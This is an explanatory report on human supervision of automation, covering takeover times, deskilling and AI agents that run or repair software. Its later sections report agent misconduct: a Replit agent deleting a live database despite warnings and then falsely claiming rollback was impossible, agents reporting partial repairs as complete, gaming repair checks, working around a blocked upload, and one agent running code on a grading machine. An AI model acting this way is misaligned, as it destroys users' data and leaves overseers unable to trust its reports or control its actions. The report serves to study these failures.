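Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after people had repeatedly used automation that worked, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They compared a computer that gave wrong advice with one that gave no advice when it should have. People often miss the first failure and then do better on later ones, once they know that the automation can fail. An experiment that averages over a dozen failures may therefore make monitoring look better than it would be in a control room where the automation fails once in five years. But volunteers lose nothing if they miss a failure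 in the laboratory, so some may not have been trying very hard.

People can also follow a computer for reasons unrelated to attention. Under the review process that consultants proposed in Michigan, an examiner might have accepted a doubtful fraud finding to avoid asking a manager for approval, which would not have been automation bias. Researchers cannot separate these cases using records of how often staff overrule a computer, but they can run laboratory experiments in which nobody needs a manager's approval.

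### Out of the loop

After someone notices a failure, somebody has to do the job. People who have been watching a task instead of doing it take over more slowly and perform it worse, which is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Bainbridge predicted it in 1983, partly because unused skills fade.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, found evidence for a different cause. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The researchers varied how much control participants kept. When the expert system failed, participants who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide. How much control they had kept strongly affected how well they understood the situation.

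Endsley and Kiris considered lost skill, poor vigilance and changes in feedback as causes of slow takeover, but judged the most likely cause to be the shift from solving a problem to watching a machine solve it. Lost skill does seem unlikely, since people don't forget how to choose a route during one laboratory session. If the same thing happens at work, an operator could practise by hand every week and still take over slowly after an hour of watching.

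Researchers use the term *situation awareness* to mean knowing what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to happen next. They often measure it by stopping a simulation, blanking the screens and asking participants questions, such as whether a particular valve is open.

Two researchers within the field, De Winter and Eisma, argued in 2024 that situation awareness is not a valid scientific concept. They cited, among other evidence, a finding by Bakdash and colleagues that situation awareness scores do not correlate well with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept and accuses the two of choosing their evidence selectively. The dispute affects explanations more than results, because researchers can time how long people take to decide after a failure without agreeing on how to explain people's awareness.

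### How long drivers take

Far more takeover experiments have studied drivers than any other group. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that measured how long drivers took to resume control after a request or a critical event. In every study, the car controlled at least its steering and speed.

Individual studies gave very different times for drivers to take over from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* compares them to identify conditions that made drivers consistently faster or slower.

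| Drivers took over sooner when | Drivers took over later when |
|---|---|
| The situation was more urgent | They had more time to spare |
| The car alerted them by sound or vibration | The alert was only visual, or there was none |
| They had already been through a takeover in the same experiment | It was their first |
| They had no phone or other device in their hands | They were holding one |
| They were not doing another task that needed their eyes | They were reading or watching something |

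Age had no consistent effect. The Tempe operator was on the wrong side of almost every row except urgency.

Urgency makes all the figures harder to interpret. If drivers respond faster when they have to, a slow takeover on an empty road shows only that they saw no reason to hurry. The researchers called for more work on the difference between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they choose to. Earlier takeovers matter too, because many experiments put each driver through several. A car owner whose automation has worked for two years is at best in the position of a participant facing the first takeover.

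The analysis also found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. Suppose drivers with empty hands take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that holding a phone doubles both numbers. The average rises from three seconds to six, but the time for a slow driver, two standard deviations above the average, rises from six seconds to 12. At 70 mph, a car travels about 620 feet in six seconds and over 1,200 feet in 12. A system that allowed eight seconds would give the average driver enough time in both conditions, but not the slow driver holding a phone.

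Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same research, note that they had only the average takeover time from each experiment. Individual drivers could have taken much longer, and collisions come from those outliers. Martens and Zhang also point out that they measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they then drove, so a driver who grabbed the wheel within a second but swerved into the next lane would still have a good takeover time.

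### More automation, worse recoveries

If watching makes people slower to take over, giving the machine more of the job might make their takeovers even worse. Human-factors researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues define it as a trade-off in which, as the automation does more, people perform better and work less hard while it functions but do worse when it fails.

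To test this, four researchers, three of whom also wrote that article, published a meta-analysis in 2014 of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers described automation as a sequence of four stages. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the treatment. Automation has a higher degree if it covers later stages or leaves the person less say within a stage.

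The original papers rarely gave the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by how well people did. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

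| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| How hard people felt they were working | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlations all have the signs that the lumberjack effect predicts, though the result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for automation's benefit is stronger than the evidence for its harm. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found roughly no relation and one found an improvement. Because the method uses ranks, it shows the direction of a change in performance but not its size, so a tau of −0.34 could reflect a half-second delay or a disaster.

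The strongest claim in the meta-analysis concerns automation that moves from helping people understand a situation to choosing what they should do. In six experiments that covered this change, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The proposed explanation, that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of what is going on, is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found.

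But only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. Without those two, the average changes from −0.34 to about −0.17 for the other seven. The boundary between understanding and choosing may well be important, but two experiments from one laboratory are weak evidence for a general rule about where to stop automating.

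In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so it did not support Endsley and Kiris's suggestion that a medium amount might give people most of the benefit while keeping them involved. Results vary a good deal between tasks, though. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on a dynamic control task, more automation went with better situation awareness and a heavier workload, and made almost no difference after a failure.

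Even where the trade-off is real, it counts against automation only if failures are common or do a lot of harm. Suppose that with a little automation, people make mistakes in 2% of ordinary cases and in 20% of cases where the automation fails. With a lot of automation, those figures are 0.5% and 60%. More automation then means fewer mistakes overall if it fails in less than about one case in 28. If a mistake during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, more automation does less harm overall only if it fails in less than about one case in 270. An employer who knows only that the rate of mistakes during failures has tripled therefore can't tell whether the automation was a bad decision.

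### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson is an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Skraaning works at the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden nuclear research simulators. They had first re-examined four older experiments from Norway and France, and came to doubt that the lumberjack effect exists in complicated workplaces.

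*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports one of these experiments in full. Licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiment compared manual operation with three levels of automation. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse, and their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness rose, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

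Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and not in the computer that guided crews through the procedures. A computer that helps people handle faults can be expected to help them with a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to make the computer go blank or recommend a wrong step.

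The measure of situation awareness is also open to objection, because crews rated which readings were important but did not have to say what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions, it might have missed a moderate effect.

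The remaining objection is that the operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, acknowledged that this result supports the lumberjack effect but gave more weight to the lack of any change in performance. People are often poor judges of their own performance, but skilled crews may also have been compensating for a difficulty they really felt. In that case, performance would have stayed level until the difficulty became too great, as it did on the flights where an autopilot or a captain kept correcting.

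Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and did not change their conclusion. Their slides list an experiment with air traffic controllers that also found no loss of performance after a failure, and two with military personnel in which more automation did not reduce situation awareness. In another of the Norwegian experiments, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers flagged 17 probable cases of people being out of the loop, had specialists examine each one, and concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. The experiment had no condition with less automation, so although the operators coped, it can't show whether they would have coped better with more to do.

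Another of their findings is a problem for both sides. They tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from the number of automatic devices, how long each was active, and how often a person had to take over from one. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. In a laboratory, the experimenter determines what counts as "more automation" by switching it on, but in a power plant with hundreds of controllers, interlocks and protective systems, the level of automation may not be a single quantity.

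On balance, Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. But this only slightly strengthens the case for the lumberjack effect in workplaces, because there is still hardly any evidence from workplaces. Unlike students, licensed crews work in teams, know the plant well and train regularly for emergencies, which could protect them from the effect. In practice, plant failures and automation failures are also often hard to separate. The Air France pilots lost their autopilot because ice had blocked the probes it depended on.

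### Do unused skills fade?

Short experiments can show how people take over after an hour of watching, but not what happens after ten years. Airline pilots are a natural group to study because their work changed early. Casner (2019) notes in *What Do We Tell Drivers* that by 1983 autopilots could follow large parts of a planned route, which freed pilots from the tedium of scanning the instruments and working the controls.

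*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. Without the usual aids, they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

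Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that people may keep such skills by following what the automation is doing, even if they do not touch the controls. Weak skills could also cause the mind-wandering, if pilots who find navigation difficult are quicker to stop following the automation.

The study usefully corrects the common belief that pilots have forgotten how to steer. Its main limitation is that Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, with no scores from before the pilots had used automation and no comparison group who had always flown without it. So some of the mental skills may have been weak from the start. Recognising a failed instrument is difficult for anyone, and a pilot may get few chances to learn it in any kind of cockpit.

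*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) does have scores from before and after doctors began using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The researchers compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

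| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors' skill really declined by that much, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

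The study shows that detection fell after the AI arrived, but not that the AI caused the fall, because something else might have changed at the same time. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In most trials AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but the last row of the table shows that here even the examinations with AI found fewer than unaided doctors had found a few months earlier. This could be because the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, but it could also be because the doctors had got worse and the AI made up only part of the loss.

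Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to its prompts and looked less actively on days without it, rather than been "deskilled". Three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose the ability to recognise a growth. If they were only looking less actively, the effect might disappear after a week of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

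In a stronger design, researchers would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to continue without it, then test both groups without AI on similar patients. Any change in patients or workload would affect both groups.

### Learning with an AI assistant

People who start their careers with automation may never learn to do the work without it. This is easier to study than the loss of existing skill, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without automation.

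*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. All knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had to write two pieces of code using Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

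The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would need to supervise an AI programmer. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily have been chance. Some participants spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they saved no time.

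Scores within the assistant group varied with how people used it. Those who handed over the whole task, or had the assistant fix each error for them, scored below 40% on average. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result, scored 65% or more, close to the group without AI. Participants were not randomly assigned to these ways of using the assistant, so those who asked better questions may already have been more curious or more capable programmers.

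Commercial bias is unlikely to explain the result, because Anthropic sells AI programming tools and a finding that they reduce learning does not help its sales. But the quiz came straight after the task and covered only one library, so the experiment does not show what people would know after a year. The participants also used a chat assistant, whereas software agents now carry out whole programming tasks with far less involvement from the user, who could learn even less as a result.

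A larger trial in a Turkish high school gave a similar result and tested a possible reason for it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly 1,000 students to practise mathematics with ordinary notes, a standard chatbot, or a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers. In practice sessions, students with the standard chatbot scored 48% better than those with notes, and students with the hints scored 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the standard chatbot group scored 17% worse than the notes group, while the hints group scored about the same as the notes group.

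The practice scores measured the student together with the software, just as a count of visible failures measures a system together with its operators. A teacher who saw only those scores would have thought both chatbots were helping. The difference appeared only when the researchers took the software away.

### Which findings carry over

| How well supported | Findings |
|---|---|
| Well established | People with other work to do miss automation failures that they would notice if they were only watching. Drivers take over more slowly when they are holding a phone or looking at something else. Automation usually improves performance while it works. |
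| Depends on the task and the people | More automation makes recovery worse in several laboratory tasks, but researchers have not shown this for trained professional crews. Its effects on workload and awareness vary even in the laboratory. AI help can reduce learning or leave it unharmed, depending on whether learners still do the thinking. |
| Rests on one study, or nearly | Pilots keep their manual skills better than their mental ones (16 pilots). Doctors detect fewer growths unaided after using AI (19 doctors, no control group). Recovery gets sharply worse once automation chooses the actions (two experiments from one group). |

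This evidence has the largest gaps for people like those involved in the accidents. Almost no experiment has followed professionals through years of highly reliable automation and then surprised them with a single failure, because it would be slow and expensive and would yield one observation per person.

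## What changes when AI agents run or repair the software?

Many programmers now supervise automation much as pilots and plant operators do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot can suggest a command that restarts a server, while an agent can also run it.

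People correct AI agents, as they do other software, so an agent's success may depend on hidden human intervention. Agents can also correct software in place of the on-call engineer.

### How often people steer agents

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn approvals off. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

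Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing it. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. In a sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

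Interruptions in 9% of turns can affect a large share of tasks. If each task takes 20 turns and interruptions come at random, 85% of tasks will include at least one. The real share is probably lower, since interruptions are likely to cluster in difficult tasks.

A completed-task rate that includes these rescues measures the agent and its user together. Suppose an agent working alone would fail 40 tasks in 100, and its users rescue 30 of them, so the firm records a 90% completion rate. A better model would fail only 20, but suppose users trust it more and rescue only 10. The firm still records 90%, although the agent fails half as often. If the firm stopped supervising the agent, completion would fall to 80% with the better model, compared with 60% with the older one.

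Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less help, because success would probably have fallen if people had intervened less out of carelessness. However, the two figures cover different sets of sessions, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. They are still more informative than what the seven driverless-vehicle companies told Senator Markey about their remote assistants.

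### What people catch when they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did programming work in a test environment. During the work, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic checker.

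| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The checker blocked 89% of the commands. Testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. A human check adds little if people miss the same things as the software.

The testers had no work of their own at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because it was about to make the checker the default on several subscription plans. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but a gap between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss. Users do take care with some decisions, and reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan requires one substantial decision, whereas permission prompts can require hundreds of small ones a day. Anthropic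 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Similar evidence comes from *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a reviewer accepts or sends back. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Experience explained the rise better than the date of the review did. In the same projects, approvals of human-written changes fell over the period.

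The study attributes the rise to habituation. The reviewers might also have learned which changes were safe to accept quickly, and only a count of the bugs they let through could show whether they had. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews. Approvals rose steadily, without sudden shifts, so the change would be hard for a manager to notice.

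Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to these supervisors. Most of them learned their work by doing it, so the interruption rates measured so far may come from people who are better prepared than the beginners now learning with an AI assistant.

### Can agents do the repairs?

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Repairing a live service tests them differently, because users keep sending requests during the repair and a fix that looks right may fail at the next restart.

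*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting faults, such as wrong database permissions or too few connections, in a workplace chat service, an online shop and a business-management system. Agents had an hour to repair each fault. A repair passed only if the service stayed healthy under continued traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

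In results published in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 64.3% of attempts at its best setting and 59% across all settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 per attempt and Opus 5.5 cost $2.00, so cost is unlikely to stop a company from using them.

Agents usually took their first correct action within minutes. In 55% of attempts they carried out every action in the researchers' solution, yet 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a queue was still draining or before duplicate records left by the fault had been cleared. In many of the others, the agent undid a correct repair, for example by setting the right connection limit and then raising it too far.

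Twelve of the 20 tasks contained more than one fault, and on these the results depended heavily on whether the agent found them all.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole of the researchers' solution | 964 | 53% |
| Part of it | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of it | 220 | 0% |

Agents marked 549 of the 595 partial repairs as complete. A manager who relied on their reports would have closed all 549 incidents, although at most 15 were over. In 782 failed attempts across all the tasks, a change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. The 2017 workshop's report describes engineers restarting the build service, and those fixes did not last either.

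Letting the models reason longer did not help much. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

The test had no human engineers for comparison. Fu and colleagues cite another 2026 test, on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The gap is large, but databases are specialised work, and agents have been improving quickly.

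In *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026), Tian, Bai and colleagues tested agents in conditions closer to a bad day on call. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and started the agent every two minutes with a list of alerts. Each fault lasted between four and 12 minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for recognising and locating faults, and a set of fixed rules with no AI came second. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time.

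The agents used two cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run, so the scores are weak evidence about what the best models can do. Six simultaneous faults are also far more than most teams ever face. The more useful result comes from running the same faults again with nobody intervening, a comparison that organisations can rarely make with people. In six of the 18 combinations of AI method and model, users got worse service with the agent than without it. The agent's effect ranged from about 50% more failed or slow requests to 23% fewer. Some of this is probably chance, since each combination had only one run on each of three applications, but it suggests that the failures an agent causes (h) can outweigh those it prevents.

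One simple agent also did worse in runs with more faults. It fully dealt with 16.7% of faults in runs with five, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop. A company can start more copies of an agent in minutes, whereas Canada's pay centre could not add trained staff that quickly. More copies would help when one agent has too many faults to attend to, but copies of the same model are likely to misdiagnose a fault in the same way, and several repairing one system might undo each other's work.

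An agent at this level could handle many routine incidents for engineers. A person or an independent test would still have to check whether each repair worked, because the agent's own report is unreliable.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's business, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had warned it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no data. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a single database.

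Lemkin could see that the records were gone, but the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The Stack was sceptical of the story. It pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature, that Lemkin had not published all his prompts, and that calling a quickly made pet project "production" was an exaggeration. These points make the loss less serious, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried to recover anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

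Amazon disputes a published account of an outage involving its AI agent, Kiro. In February 2026 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's cloud engineers had let Kiro change a system the previous December. According to the report, the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service for customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon says user error caused the interruption, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and that any tool or manual action could have caused it too. The interruption affected a service for tracking cloud spending in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

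Both accounts could be true. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but an engineer with the same access might not have deleted anything. To find out whether the AI mattered, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers make damaging changes with the same permissions. Amazon did not say in its statement who restored the service. Its safeguards now include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds another person to the process.

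In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one in which customers could not check out for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this mention was later deleted. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

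If Amazon is right, one could reasonably attribute that incident to human error, bad documentation or AI. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed useful evidence, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### Workarounds that agents do not report

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic checker blocked the attempt. If Claude had picked another internal drive, the user would have received the report, and perhaps nobody would have learned that the first drive was broken. Such a workaround can hide a problem without any intent to conceal it, just as the nurse who fetched linen from another ward left the shortage hidden.

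Other evidence suggests this is not an isolated case. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Fu and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes tried to pass the checks without doing the job as intended, for example by making a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair. They used AI models to classify these attempts, and the classifications did not always agree. According to NDTV, Lemkin also alleged that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

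When agents retry failed requests, they can hide a fault even if the retries themselves do no harm. Suppose an internal service fails one request in five, and agents try each request up to three times. If the failures are independent, users see only one failure in 125. If the service deteriorates until it fails half the time, they see one in eight. A manager who looked only at the final results would have had little warning of this decline, although the service was already failing a fifth of its requests.

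People who work around a fault every day get tired, complain or leave, which can eventually alert a manager. Agents do none of this, and their extra attempts may show up only as a slightly larger computing bill. A fault that would have worn out a team of nurses could therefore last for years.

### Could agents make repairs more visible?

Agents can also leave a far better record of their work than the nurses or Fujitsu's support staff did. In Incident-Arena, 2,967 of 3,000 attempts left a usable record of the agent's actions, so the researchers could see when each agent found the right repair and whether it later undid that repair. They could also have another agent attempt the same incident from the same starting point, whereas an engineer who already knows the answer can't start afresh.

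This lets a company count hidden interventions that nobody could count before. It could list every retry, restart and changed setting, and look for faults that agents keep meeting. It could also record each time a person stops or corrects an agent, as Anthropic did when it published the number of human interventions per session.

But a log of actions does not show whether they were necessary or whether they worked. An agent's summary may not help, because it can be wrong, as with the 549 partial repairs marked complete and the false message about Replit's rollback. The log is useful only if someone compares it with independent measurements of the service, taken for long enough to catch a repair that does not last.

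Someone also has to read the record of what the agent did. Agents in Incident-Arena took 68 steps on average. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each step needs 34 minutes for one incident, or about 57 hours for 100. Companies will probably use other software to select what people see, and then they will need to know what that software misses.

The record must also be kept where the agent cannot alter it. Fu and colleagues kept their grading data separate from the agents, but in an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the setup to run its own code on the grading machine. An agent that can do this may also be able to alter the record.

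Not everyone who depends on a system will see its log. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests from its business customers' agents into complete sessions, so it may know little about how people correct its model. The customer may have the full record but treat the number of interventions as a trade secret, as Waymo does.

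## How can people be kept able to intervene?

A person can take over from a machine only if they have enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. Suppose a machine gives its operator 10 seconds' warning, but the operator needs 4 seconds to notice the warning, 15 to understand what is wrong and 3 to act. The takeover fails because the operator needs 22 seconds in total.

Greater alertness cannot close this gap, because an operator who noticed the warning instantly would still need 18 seconds. A clearer display would have to cut the time to understand from 15 seconds to 3. The practical remedies are to warn the operator at least 12 seconds earlier or have the machine stop safely by itself.

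Even 22 seconds is enough only for an average operator. If operators' times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, half of them would still be too late, and the designer would have to allow 32 seconds for about 98% to succeed.

Understanding a problem can take far longer than 15 seconds. The Air France pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and they had more than four minutes, but they never recognised the stall. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators had hours. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe on 28 March 1979 accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. No instrument directly showed how much cooling water there was, so the operators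 inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much, and turned off the backup pumps. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

### Showing trouble early

Bainbridge thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Engineers often want the opposite, *graceful degradation*, in which performance declines a little at a time. That is good for users, but it makes a failure harder for operators to notice. The two aims are compatible if the system keeps the service going and shows its operators how much it is compensating for faults.

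*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes how automation can hide the effect of ice on one wing of an aircraft. The crew may then take over too late, or get what the paper calls a "bumpy transfer of control".

The China Airlines flight shows how much time an earlier signal could give. The autopilot could turn the control wheel up to 22.9 degrees. An alarm set at half that angle would have sounded before 10:13:10, when the wheel had already reached 20 degrees. The alarm would have come at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

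An autopilot might use half its range in ordinary turbulence, so an alarm set at that level could sound when nothing is wrong. Klein and colleagues warn that alarms with fixed thresholds usually go off too early or too late. Suppose an alarm sounds needlessly on one flight in 100, and the danger is real on one flight in 10,000. Crews would hear about 100 false alarms for every true one and probably learn to ignore the alarm. A dial that always shows how much of its range the autopilot is using avoids false alarms, but it helps only if the pilot looks at it.

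Supervisors also need to be able to change what the automation is doing. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, describe two basic requirements. Users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next (*observability*), and redirect it easily when they need to (*directability*).

Etsy's monitoring system, Kale, is a simple software example. According to O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines*, one part of it flags measurements that look unusual but takes no action. Engineers can then use the other part to search for graphs with a similar shape, which may point to a common cause. They make the diagnosis themselves, so they stay in practice, but this takes more of their time than an automatic repair would. The article describes the design but does not test whether it shortened outages.

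Making a system observable can also slow it down. Bainbridge pointed out that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a rate that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so staff could not have checked individual trades and could only have watched totals and limits.

Klein and colleagues list ten requirements for automation that works with people as part of a team. Nash presented the same list to software engineers in 2024. The examples in this table are invented.

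| Requirement | What it could mean for a program that repairs a web service |
|---|---|
| Commit to the shared task and signal any withdrawal from it | It reports that it has given up on a repair |
| Keep a model of what others are doing and intend to do | It waits if an engineer is already restarting the same server |
| Be predictable | It handles the same alarm in the same way each time |
| Be directable | An engineer can confine it to one server while it is running |
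| Make its status and intentions obvious | It displays each command before running it |
| Interpret other people's signals | It treats a halt to new releases as a sign of trouble |
| Negotiate goals | It asks whether to restore the service or save the data first |
| Plan collaboratively | Engineers can change the plan halfway through |
| Help manage attention | It lists one urgent alarm above fifty minor ones |
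| Keep the cost of coordination down | It does not ask permission for trivial steps |

The list draws on research into teamwork and cockpits, but Klein and colleagues did not test whether systems that meet its requirements fail less often. Some of the requirements also conflict. They note that automation that adapts more to its user may become less predictable, and every extra signal takes up somebody's time. In an army exercise they watched, a commander had to call a staff member to check that he had noticed a change on their shared display.

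In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable automation could take a full part in this kind of teamwork. AI agents can now discuss goals and plans in ordinary language, which makes several of the requirements easier to meet. It is still hard to make their status obvious, because they often report partial repairs as complete.

### Keeping people in practice

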